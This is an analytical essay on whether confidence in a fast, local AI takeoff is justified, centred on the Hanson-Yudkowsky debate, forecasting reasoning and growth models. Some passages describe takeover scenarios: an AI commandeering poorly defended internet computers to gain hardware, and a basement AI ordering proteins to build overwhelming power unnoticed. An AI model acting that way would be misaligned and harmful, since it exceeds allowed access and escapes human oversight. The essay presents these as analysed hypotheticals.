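# Can High Confidence in a Fast, Local AI Takeoff Be Justified?

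## What is being predicted, and what confidence in it means

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one. Some writers expect that a single AI project could go from unremarkable to more capable than the rest of the world combined within weeks, and some of them are highly confident of this. Others also expect AI to surpass people, but think the change will take years, or will spread across the whole economy with no project far ahead. Governments would have reason to care who is right. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks a country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if those six months translated into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. In a slower takeoff, the same six months would give a much smaller advantage.

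The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. His argument relies on a feedback loop, now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Good gave no figure for how long the explosion would last, and his argument does not cover whether one machine or many would take part.

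Late in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over these points in blog posts for several weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments. "Foom" was their nickname for a takeoff that is both fast and local. Yudkowsky argued that such a takeoff was possible, and Hanson doubted it. Most later writers on the subject take their questions from that exchange.

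### Fast, local, discontinuous

A takeoff is fast if it lasts hours to months rather than years or decades. This cutoff is a convention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the vocabulary, reserved "fast" for minutes to days and put months and years in a middle category. A takeoff is local if it happens inside one project, which ends up far ahead of everyone else, including other AI developers. It is discontinuous if ability jumps well above what the earlier trend predicted. The size of such a jump can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If scores on a test of ability had been rising by five points a year and one new system added fifty, the jump would equal ten years of progress.

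People regularly conflate these claims, but each can be true without the others. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which catalogues the meanings in use, opens by noting that people who argue for a "fast" or "slow" takeoff often turn out to mean something quite different from what their listener assumed.

Hanson forecast very fast growth but denied that any single AI would pull away from the rest. He expected the next big change in economic growth to take a few years at most, and the world economy afterwards to double every week to every month. An economy that doubles monthly grows about a thousandfold in ten months. The transition might take too long to count as fast by the definition above, but the growth after it would be fast. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes a version of this picture called "intelligence combustion", in which the whole world economy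 pushes AI forward and no one system contributes more than a tiny fraction. Yudkowsky attributed the rough view to Hanson and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

A takeoff can also be local without being fast. During the debate, Yudkowsky said that the core of his argument did not need a one-week takeoff and would work just as well with one lasting two years. Hanson answered that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that the takeoff would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years, though hard, is "hardly unheard-of". Two years is outside the fast range, but the outcome he feared, one project far ahead of everyone else, is the same.

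Progress can be fast without any discontinuity. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper imagine a lab that trains an AI able to replace its human staff and so multiplies its workforce 100,000-fold. If those AIs do AI research, vastly superhuman systems could follow in under a year. The curve of progress would be very steep, but it need not have a break.

A discontinuity in AI progress can occur without a fast or local takeoff. Suppose a university group publishes a new training method, every developer adopts it within a month, and all their systems improve as much as they would have in ten years at the old rate. Progress then returns to its earlier pace, and getting from human level to far beyond it still takes decades.

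High confidence in foom means high confidence that takeoff will be both fast and local. The probability of both cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one. Smooth progress so far does not refute foom, since smooth growth can be fast. Evidence that AI progress is speeding up does not establish it either, because every developer might be speeding up at once.

### Credence, calibration and two ways to forecast

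A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone with a 10% credence in foom would, roughly, consider nine-to-one odds against it a fair bet. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such claims come true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Good calibration means that the stated probabilities can be taken at face value, but it doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but her forecasts will be nearly useless.

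Forecasts of rain can be tested every day, but a fast, local takeoff would probably happen only once. Suppose one person gives it a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If it never happens, that hardly favours the first person's forecast over the second's, since they gave that outcome 99% and 90%. If it does happen, that is a good deal of evidence for the second forecast, which gave it ten times the probability, but the evidence may come too late to be useful. In the meantime, an observer can judge the two people only by their record on other questions and the reasons they give.

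Those reasons fall into two kinds. The inside view forecasts from a model of the causes at work in the case itself, and the outside view forecasts from how similar past cases turned out. Someone who wants to know how long a kitchen renovation will take can list the jobs and add up an estimate for each, which is the inside view, or ask how long her neighbours' renovations took, which is the outside view. The outside view works better for renovations, because people who plan job by job tend to leave out the things that go wrong. Yudkowsky accepted this for problems drawn from a group of causally similar ones. But the outside view requires a reference class, the set of past cases chosen as similar, and for smarter-than-human AI that choice is disputed. A forecaster could pick new software products, past changes in economic growth, or the arrival of humans among the other apes, and get a different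 answer each time. Yudkowsky therefore fell back on what he called the weak inside view, causal reasoning that yields only loose, qualitative conclusions. Hanson relied mainly on concepts from the study of economic growth, which many researchers had already used to make sense of very different events.

### The numbers of 2008

Early in their debate, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it would more likely than not appear within a century. He thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning change "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put that chance at less than 1%, and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

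The second figure is Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's view. In the reply printed with the post, Yudkowsky credited the idea to Good and did not correct the number. Taken as it stands, over 10% is far from high confidence, and someone who gives foom a 12% chance expects it not to happen. Hanson was the more confident of the two, being more than 99% sure that it would not happen. Their estimates still differ by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to change what someone would do, since few people would ignore a one-in-ten chance of one machine overpowering the world.

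Hanson was much less certain of his own growth forecast. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the historical pattern behind it failed, he gave the failure a probability of roughly a quarter to a half. If foom would count as a break in the pattern, his estimate of less than 1% for foom implies a probability of less than 4% given a break (1% divided by a quarter), or less than 2% if the chance of a break was a half. So his doubt about foom did not rest only on trust in the pattern, since he thought a sudden, lone, superpowerful machine was unlikely even if the pattern broke.

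His wording also combines several claims and gives no date. "Single" makes the takeoff local, "suddenly" makes it fast, and "without warning" comes close to making it discontinuous. "Hand-coded" adds a condition about how the AI is built. Hanson thought that software copies of human brains would probably arrive before anyone wrote an AI directly, and Yudkowsky thought the reverse. Part of the gap between 1% and 10% may therefore come from their disagreement about which technology arrives first, a disagreement Hanson himself described as modest.

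### If it happens at all

Good was more confident about what would follow from a machine that could design a better one than about whether or when such a machine would exist. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), which appeared three years before his famous paper, suggests building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. This machine would be educated, taught its own construction and asked to design a larger and far more economical machine. "At this stage", Good wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science, meaning one far faster than any before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, but allowed that his expectations might be wrong and that machines might turn out merely to be very good at storing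 and retrieving information. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence would not be limited in this way.

"Unquestionably" belongs to a conditional forecast, a claim about what follows if something else happens first. The date and the "odds on" belong to an unconditional one. A forecaster can consistently be confident in the first and doubtful of the second. Suppose she is 90% sure that foom would follow if a project built an AI able to take over its own redesign, but sees a 15% chance that any project will build one in the next twenty years. If foom can't happen any other way, her unconditional credence in it for that period is 0.90 × 0.15, or 13.5%.

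Yudkowsky's statements in the debate were often conditional. He wrote that people would probably regard the jump in capability as fast "if it happens at all". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky, also hedged, writing that humans may create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion may follow shortly thereafter.

How much confidence a conditional forecast deserves depends a good deal on its condition. Yudkowsky described an AI that reaches the point where it can improve itself "sustainably, strongly", and then undergoes a vast increase in capability. Given that condition, the conclusion is hard to deny, because strong and sustained self-improvement is already most of a takeoff. The disagreement is then about whether such a point exists, how near human level it is, and whether one project would reach it well ahead of the others.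 A forecast with a plainer condition, such as an AI that can do the work of an ordinary AI researcher, is more informative about the world and deserves less confidence.

### Steps in a chain, or separate routes

An argument can have likely steps and still support its conclusion only weakly. Suppose that foom requires all of the following: someone builds a human-level AI by writing software rather than by copying brains; that AI can improve its own design; the improvements keep coming; the need for experiments or new hardware doesn't delay it for long; and the project keeps its gains to itself while it pulls ahead. If each step has a 90% chance of holding, and the steps are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't change the odds of another, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% a step, it is about 33%. Being 90% sure of all five independent steps requires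 being about 98% sure of each.

That figure assumes the steps are independent. If they tend to be true together, the joint probability can rise as high as 90%, and if they tend to exclude one another, it can fall to 50%. A fair objection to the whole exercise is that a critic can split any argument into more steps and make the product as low as they like. Estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones hold avoids this problem, because many of the extra steps will then be close to certain.

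In 2008 Yudkowsky replied that his arguments were alternatives, and he put three of them as slogans. Computers get steadily cheaper and faster with people doing the research, and he asked what happens when computers do it. Humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees but have very similar brain designs, so small improvements in design just above the chimpanzee's level must bring large gains in power. Humans have only about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, while an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times its former computing power. He called the three "to some extent" disjunctive, meaning that a takeoff could follow even if only one were true. Each further alternative makes a takeoff more probable. If each of three independent routes had a 40% chance of being enough by itself, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. He cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes,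 who observed that lawyers avoid arguing in this form before juries, although a claim with several possible grounds is more probable than one that needs them all.

The reply is logically sound, but the qualifier "to some extent" matters because the three routes are not independent. If each further gain in intelligence required far more effort than the last, all three would weaken together, and the true figure would be somewhere between 40% and 78%. All three also lead to a rapid rise in ability, but none by itself shows that the rise would happen inside one project, so locality is still a separate requirement. Someone who accepted the 78% and thought a fast takeoff had a 50% chance of being local would put foom at 39%.

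## The case for confidence: reasoning from causes

On 1 December 2008, thirteen days after Hanson guessed that the probability of foom was "over 10%", Yudkowsky wrote that at some point in the development of AI "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. The AI he had in mind would be far smarter than anything else around, and would soon produce technology that people would need decades to develop. "Likely" is stronger than "over 10%", but Yudkowsky gave no number, and he doubted that anyone could calculate the course of a takeoff. His confidence came from a view about which questions causal reasoning can settle.

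### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems into three kinds. In the first, every part behaves predictably, so a forecaster can calculate an outcome nobody has seen, as engineers can plot the path of the first moon rocket before its launch. In the second, the problem resembles many earlier ones, as a kitchen renovation does, and here he accepted the outside view. In the third, the problem is new in kind because the underlying causes have changed. Here he trusted only the weak inside view, and only on questions where the support is "lopsided".

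Yudkowsky set this out after Hanson suggested, when they met in Oxford, that they check Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. He wrote that the idea had never occurred to him. He thought his theory could support "things should speed up here" but not a claim that some doubling time would halve. When he was younger, he had tried to use Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, to predict when AI would arrive. He gave that up after deciding that the hardware an AI needs depends on how well the AI is designed.

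Moore's Law was also Yudkowsky's main example of why a causal argument can be more reliable than extending a trend. Human engineers cause the trend, and they have all thought at roughly the same speed. Extending the graph from 2008 to 2015 assumed only that engineers would carry on as before, and he said he wouldn't bet against that. Extending it past the arrival of superhuman AI assumes that the rate of progress would stay the same even if something much better replaced the engineers. He predicted that progress would speed up if the engineers' minds ran a million times faster, and said he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down instead.

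Past data can't show whether computing power grows with calendar time or with the amount of thinking researchers have done, because the two have always risen together. The two rules would predict different results only if researchers sped up. Hanson replied that economists usually combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed of thought into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky answered that if researchers were software, a firm with chips a hundred times faster could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or choose any mix of the two. The firm would choose whichever worked best, so the gain would be at least as large as the gain from speed alone.

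The weak inside view is very persuasive here, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Few people would deny that faster engineers would make faster progress. It doesn't follow that the change would take weeks or happen inside one project. Yudkowsky also found it hard to name a past case in which this kind of causal argument and a trend had given opposite forecasts, so he had no record of how often the causal argument had been right.

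### Cascades, cycles and insight

To argue for foom, Yudkowsky needed reasons to expect abrupt jumps as well as faster progress. One was the cascade, in which each improvement makes the next one possible. Farming led people to settle, settled people traded repeatedly and kept records of debts, and those records led to writing. He suspected that human intelligence also came from a series of improvements, one that never began in chimpanzees. Another reason was insight, a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He expected an AI to jump ahead when it became able to do AI theory for itself.

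He also listed cycles, in which a process's output feeds back into its input, and gave the first nuclear reactor as an example. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built it at the University of Chicago by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further splits each split causes is called k. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with the 57th layer in place, the team gradually withdrew the last control rod, which absorbs neutrons. After each step, the radiation rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes, and he let the reactor run for 28 minutes.

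If k had been 0.9994, each split would have started a chain that eventually died out, with an average length of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k), or about 1,667 splits. At 1.0006 the sum grows without limit. A change in k of about one part in a thousand therefore separates a reaction that fades from one that grows until something stops it. Someone who had seen nothing alarming in the first 56 layers and expected the same of the 57th would have been badly wrong.

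The example shows that a small, smooth change in a cause can produce a sharp change in behaviour. But Fermi could calculate k, and nobody knows how to calculate it for a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky said the analogy was inexact. Neutrons split atoms the same way over and over, whereas an AI has to invent a new improvement each time.

The value of k also doesn't determine the speed by itself, because speed depends on how long each generation takes. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction needs about 1,155 generations to double. Fermi's pile doubled about every two minutes, so each generation took about a tenth of a second on average. Yudkowsky noted that an accident with a sphere of plutonium could double the neutron output in a tenth of a second at the same k, because its generations are far shorter. If each round of AI self-improvement took a month, the same k would give one doubling every 96 years.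 Crossing the threshold is therefore not enough for a fast takeoff, which also needs either short rounds or a k well above 1.

Programs that improve themselves had already existed, and all of them had stopped improving. An optimising compiler translates code into machine instructions and makes it run faster. Yudkowsky imagined running one on itself. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the next brings the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%. This is the same sum as before, with k at 0.2. His other example was Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980. Eurisko could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules, and it became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Then it stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought that it lacked insight and so could only search blindly or by simple procedures.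 His explanation is plausible, but all his examples were below the threshold, and the existence of anything above it was still an inference.

### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky's remaining reason was recursion, which he thought marked the sharpest break with the past. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky in 2001, and also applies it to cases where people still do almost all the work. In 2008, Yudkowsky used it more narrowly to mean an AI rewriting the algorithms it thinks with.

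Suppose an AI's memory uses method X, and someone asks the AI to invent a better method of storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, but the AI can install the new method in itself and start its next task with a better memory. People have never been able to do this. They have improved their knowledge and research methods, but their brains have stayed much the same for ten thousand years.

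Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting money. Someone who owns a bond and spends the interest receives the same amount each year, so the total interest received grows linearly, y = mt. Someone who buys more bonds with the interest has dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially. In his account, human brains of constant design had produced roughly exponential progress in technology. If technology began improving the minds that produce it, he expected progress to stop following that curve and either peter out, because each improvement led to too few others, or run away. He called this "flatline or FOOM". A takeoff at a pace comfortable for people would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

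The keyhole claim is the weakest step in this argument. If progress follows dy/dt = √y, then y grows roughly as t²/4, which neither stops nor explodes, and many other rules give similar growth. The equation doesn't specify a unit of time, so people could find such growth slow or fast. Yudkowsky did allow for loopholes, including the possibility that deliberate design might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not, but he thought this one contrived. Hanson thought researchers pick the easiest discoveries first, and on that view diminishing returns are what we should normally expect.

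Yudkowsky also described a route to fast takeoff that did not begin with recursion. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors, whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents a great deal of computing power. If ten thousand times the hardware made it improve only ten times as fast, fifty years would become five. Each later improvement would also run on the larger hardware, and so might lead to more improvements. Five years is still too long to count as fast, so this extra feedback would have to shorten the time further. The route also depends on the AI starting small. An AI that already occupied a large share of the world's best computers could not expand ten thousandfold, and Yudkowsky conceded that such an AI might not foom.

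### Researchers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) tested whether a feedback loop is strong by adding to the accumulated total and seeing whether the rate of increase responds. His example is a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and announces that he has discovered recursion. His income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there. This isn't a strong loop, because if he unexpectedly received $10,000, he would spend it and his future income would be the same as before. If he were in the habit of investing half of any money he found, the $10,000 would raise his income.

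Yudkowsky applied this to the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers already used computers to design computers. He guessed that working with machines from 1998 would lengthen the time between doublings from eighteen months to about nineteen, and that working with machines from 2018 would shorten it to about seventeen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate modern chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and spend somewhat more on them. Neither worked at Intel, and Yudkowsky invited anyone who did to correct him.

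He then supposed that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they made. Let y be the amount of time the engineers have experienced. If chip speed is exponential in the time engineers spend thinking, it equals e^y, in suitable units. Faster chips make the engineers' own time pass faster by the same factor, so:

dy/dt = e^y

Dividing by e^y and integrating gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant, and therefore:

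y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and y goes to plus infinity. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so they do the next eighteen months of work in nine calendar months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings happen within 36 months. If the chips improve continuously instead of in steps, y goes to infinity after about 26 months.

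Yudkowsky said that this was not a realistic forecast, and that physics almost certainly rules out infinite computation. He wanted to show how much the feedback changes the curve. The loop passes his test easily, since chips from six doublings ahead would make growth 64 times as fast in calendar time. Delays would shrink too. If chip progress stalled in 2020 until the engineers made a breakthrough that took them ten years of their own time, the delay would last only about two weeks, because chips would have doubled eight times since 2008 and the engineers would be thinking 256 times as fast.

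The model assumes that everything the engineers need speeds up with them, including robots, sensors and factories. If a tenth of the work behind each doubling, such as a chemical process in a factory, always takes its ordinary time, then no doubling can take less than 1.8 months, and growth no longer reaches infinity. It instead becomes a steady exponential at about ten times the old rate, or roughly a hundredfold a year, so the qualitative conclusion still holds. But in this model the whole economy runs on the chips and no single project pulls ahead, so it is an argument for a fast takeoff but not for a local one.

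### A brain in a box in a basement

The local part of the forecast was nicknamed "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team with little money or attention builds an AI that becomes overwhelmingly powerful before anyone outside notices. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI orders custom proteins over the internet, with delivery in 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular machinery. Hanson found it extreme that a week-old AI in a box could know enough to build an industry stronger than the rest of the world from a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in every living cell, are already general-purpose factories that can copy themselves.

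One team could get this far ahead only if its gains did not spread to others. Yudkowsky argued that they would not, because AIs would have trouble sharing what they learned. If two AIs with identical code each saw an apple for the first time, they would form their own concepts of it and build on them separately, so neither could simply load the other's thoughts. Sharing would be much harder between AIs with different designs. In 2008 new AI programs sometimes started from shared data, but nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into them. Improvements to an AI's own code would be even harder to pass on. AIs sophisticated enough to trade such improvements would already understand AI theory, and by his account the takeoff would have begun before then.

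He also thought that an AI could not match people at a demanding job such as biology research without a general mind. He compared an AI that did so to a world economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. If he was right, useful general abilities would arrive together.

Much of this describes the AI field in 2008, and he left it to others to argue that things would change. If developers came to build their systems on similar designs, or if methods spread quickly between companies, the barrier to sharing would be much lower. A developer could also gain a lead without this barrier. A commenter in the thread *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011* rejected the basement picture but thought the US National Security Agency showed how a secretive organisation could get ahead and stay there.

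Yudkowsky also said his analysis allowed for researchers smoothly improving an AI to the ability of an average person without its being able to improve itself, though he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. He ruled out three other outcomes. In the first, an AI improves itself to the level of a very smart human and then stops. In the second, researchers push an AI past that level and it goes on improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion. The third is the economy-wide speed-up he attributed to Hanson, in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills. Ruling out outcomes makes his forecast testable, which counts in its favour, but much of it can be checked only once AI is near human level.

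### Deciding how sure to be

Yudkowsky began from the premise that the future is hard to predict and that conclusions that seem forced should be rare. He wrote that if he had seen the outcomes on a hundred planets like Earth, he would be talking about those instead. Without that evidence, he checked his reasoning in several ways. One was to rely on alternative arguments, as with his three slogans. Another was to see whether he could work out an argument in detail and then compress it to fit on a T-shirt. If he could, he thought the argument probably did not depend on every detail being right.

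The T-shirt test catches forecasts that need a long list of specific events, but it cannot catch simple arguments that are wrong, and there are many of those. Yudkowsky said he would not find any of his slogans compelling if the slogan were the whole argument.

Yudkowsky also relied on what he called antipredictions, claims that sound bold but, according to their defenders, only deny special status to a narrow range of outcomes. His example was a man who told an interviewer that his odds of winning a new Australian lottery were fifty-fifty, because "either I win or I don't". Telling this man "You won't win" is close to a statement of ignorance, since he holds one combination out of millions, though it may sound to him like a confident claim that needs evidence. In the same way, Yudkowsky thought, people treat takeoffs lasting a few years as the natural default only because that length of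 time is familiar. A week contains about 10⁴⁹ Planck times (the natural unit of time in fundamental physics), and human timescales have no special place on a scale running from the Planck time to the age of the universe.

He put figures on this for an AI running on 2 GHz processors, which perform two billion steps a second. He wrote that an AI that fooms at all would probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the region between "isn't all that wide a target". At that speed, 10¹⁵ steps take about six days and 10¹⁹ about 158 years. He added that a faster AI would overtake one on the slower path.

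Whether the target is wide depends on the range that contains it. The gap between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ covers four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For three different ranges, the table spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude, which is roughly what his argument does.

| Assumed range of takeoff lengths | Under 6 days | 6 days to 158 years | Over 158 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ to 10²¹ steps (83 minutes to 15,800 years) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
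| One step to the age of the universe | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| One Planck time to the age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |

The middle region covers 4 of 8 orders of magnitude in the narrowest range and 4 of about 61 in the widest. Yudkowsky's claim looks right for the widest range, but more than half of that range is shorter than a single processor step, and no takeoff could be that short. Once those lengths are excluded, the answer depends on the minimum amount of work a takeoff needs, and the two sides disagree about that amount.

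Spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude is also a choice. Spreading it evenly over the years from zero to 15,800 would give a takeoff of under six days a chance of about one in a million. Hardly anyone would defend that spread, since it makes a takeoff of 10,000 to 15,800 years far more likely than one of under a century. But the lottery player's mistake was to divide the possibilities in a convenient way and give each part equal weight. A lottery machine makes every combination equally likely, whereas nothing comparable makes every order of magnitude equally likely for a takeoff.

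Some of this supports Yudkowsky. A takeoff of up to six months still counts as fast, and six months is about 10¹⁶·⁵ steps, well inside his middle region. If the slowest takeoffs never matter because faster ones overtake them, then even the narrowest range in the table gives a fast takeoff a probability of about 58%. But that figure comes entirely from the assumptions, and it concerns only speed, not whether one project would pull ahead. Yudkowsky called his version of the argument "pretty naive". The argument is a fair objection to people who dismiss a takeoff of days merely because it sounds strange, but it gives little reason to expect one.

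Finally, he asked himself three questions about how strong a prediction should be: what he thought he knew and why he thought he knew it, how worried he was that he would one day have to write an excuse for being wrong, and how indignant he would feel if things turned out otherwise. If he would be as indignant as if he had read that Mars had begun to orbit the Sun in squares, he took this as a sign that he must have an extremely strong argument, and then tried to say what it was.

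Only the question about what he knew is directly about evidence. The other two measure how convinced he was, which helps show what he really believed, but people can be deeply convinced and wrong. His milder example of something that would make him indignant was banks charging negative interest on loans. He had good reasons for thinking this absurd, but it happened within eleven years. In 2019 Jyske Bank in Denmark offered a ten-year mortgage at minus 0.5%, although fees meant that borrowers might still pay back a little more than they had borrowed.

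### What later defenders claim

In 2021 Yudkowsky gave a more precise account of his confidence in written comments to Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk. He thought it very likely that John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, could improve himself to far beyond human ability if he ran as software, thought at high speed, and could read his own source code and test altered copies of himself. His "strong prediction" was that an AI well above von Neumann's level would foom. He was less sure about AIs further below that level, but warned that his uncertainty was not evidence that foom requires an AI far above human ability.

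He also separated this from the question of how quickly AI would reach that level. Tallinn pictured the threshold as the edge of a pit. Yudkowsky said that a system might slide towards the edge because developers used more computing power, and that his model was little guide to how fast it would slide. By then he had also conceded that AI in the 2010s had advanced faster and generalised sooner than in the picture he defended against Hanson. His high confidence was therefore conditional on an AI that was already extraordinarily capable, and it could be fully justified even if AI took many years to get there and several companies arrived at about the same time. Tallinn added that humans ended up close to the edge without going over it, which he thought limited how sharp the edge could be.

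Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their confidence is also conditional. They hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They think this outcome is much easier to predict than when or how it will happen. They take seriously the possibility that an AI will speed up AI research, but their conclusion does not require this to happen within weeks or inside one small project. Someone could accept the book's main claim and still give foom a low probability.

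Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might inform the design of AI, defended a view much closer to the 2008 picture in his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom". He acknowledged that the great majority of AI safety researchers regard it as either extraordinarily unlikely or already refuted, and that some of them laugh at it. "It's still what I believe", he wrote, stating a belief rather than a probability. He disagrees with them because they expect large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, to develop into superintelligence, and he doesn't. If superintelligence comes from some other design, the gradual progress of chatbots is weak evidence about how suddenly it would arrive. For the same reason, he can't cite their rapid progress in support of foom, so his confidence has to come from his account of how a design that nobody has built yet would work.

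## The case against confidence: untested concepts and growth history

In 2008 Hanson objected to this sort of confidence, which rests on one person's account of a system nobody has built. He thought that such accounts, though not always wrong, are too easy to produce, and that someone who has just invented a concept can't yet know whether it is any good.

### Test near, apply far

Hanson used "abstraction" to mean a concept or model that ignores some details of a thing to emphasise others. His example was a hammer. To work out how hard it hits, a person needs to know its length, the mass of its head and its recoil. To see why nobody should hold it up in a thunderstorm, they need only know that it is long and conducts electricity. Neither description is deeper than the other. Yudkowsky had contrasted deep causal reasoning with surface analogy, and Hanson replied that an abstraction should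 be judged by whether it gives useful answers to the question at hand.

Hanson therefore preferred vetted abstractions, meaning general concepts that many researchers have tested against varied data. He saw a takeoff as a sudden speed-up in the growth of a system whose capacity depends mainly on what it knows. Economists had studied such growth for decades, and thousands of them had tried out the concepts. Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few other analysts had adopted and nobody had applied to many different events.

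In a post called "Test Near, Apply Far", he explained why this matters most for distant questions: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the far future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the method should test it on short-term questions, where many forecasts can be checked quickly and compared with those from other methods. Likewise, he argued, a physicist who proposes a new kind of matter to explain the vast voids in the distant universe should first try to find or make some nearby.

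Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions tested before it appeared. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers of the time might not have had enough evidence to forecast it decently. So the rule of using only tested abstractions can make a forecaster miss something new. Dropping the rule doesn't solve this, because the forecaster then has no way to tell the rare good new concept from the many bad ones. The rule is a reason for low confidence in any forecast that depends on untested concepts, including a very confident forecast that foom won't happen.

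### A history of sudden speed-ups

Hanson based his own forecast on the long history of growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in the year of the debate, he divided the past into eras, each with a roughly steady growth rate, and argued that the world had jumped from one to the next. The table gives the four eras he cited against Yudkowsky. He gave no doubling time for animal brains, so that figure is the era's length divided by his count of doublings.

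| Era | Start (years before 2008) | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million | about 37 million years | 16 |
| Hunting and gathering | 2 million | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 10,000 | about 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | 200 | about 15 years | 10 so far |

The quantity that grows changes from era to era, from brain size to the number of hunter-gatherers to economic output. Hanson estimates that each jump from one era to the next multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250 and took less time than one doubling at the old rate. He applied those multipliers to today's growth to forecast a world economy that doubles every week to every month, and he thought the jump could come within the century.

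The arithmetic contains a mistake. Fifteen years is 180 months, so dividing by his multipliers of 60 to 250 gives a doubling time of three months to about three weeks, which is still extraordinarily short.

Hanson proposed a possible cause for this pattern. An improvement confined to a small sector, such as mining or transport, could not speed up the whole economy very much, but machines able to do nearly all human work could, because most income in rich countries pays for human labour. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he noted that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The economy grows more slowly than that because extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and people take decades to raise. If factories could also make the workers, output would depend on capital alone. Economists write this as Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital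 and A is a constant. Output would then grow as fast as people reinvested it, and Hanson thought a doubling every month or so plausible. This explosion needs no recursive self-improvement, because the machines never have to become smarter than the people they replace.

The same view of growth made Hanson doubt that a lone superpowerful AI would emerge. A complex product depends on thousands of parts, so a large gain in one of them usually helps the whole only a little. Most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use things. A large system should therefore improve smoothly, and the world economy, which has more parts than any other system, should improve most smoothly. Hanson pointed to estimates of world output from 1950 to 2003, in which no single technology had much visible effect.

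The history supports less than the table might suggest. Hanson himself gave the pattern a 25–50% chance of failing, and a simple calculation supports his caution. Suppose the next multiplier comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and their order carries no information. With n earlier values, the chance that the next falls between the smallest and largest is (n − 1)/(n + 1). This is 60% if we count four earlier jumps by including Hanson's very speculative fifth era, the growth of the universe before animals. It is 33% if only farming and industry count. His estimate of the chance of failure looks about right for four jumps and low for two, although he was asking only that the series continue "roughly".

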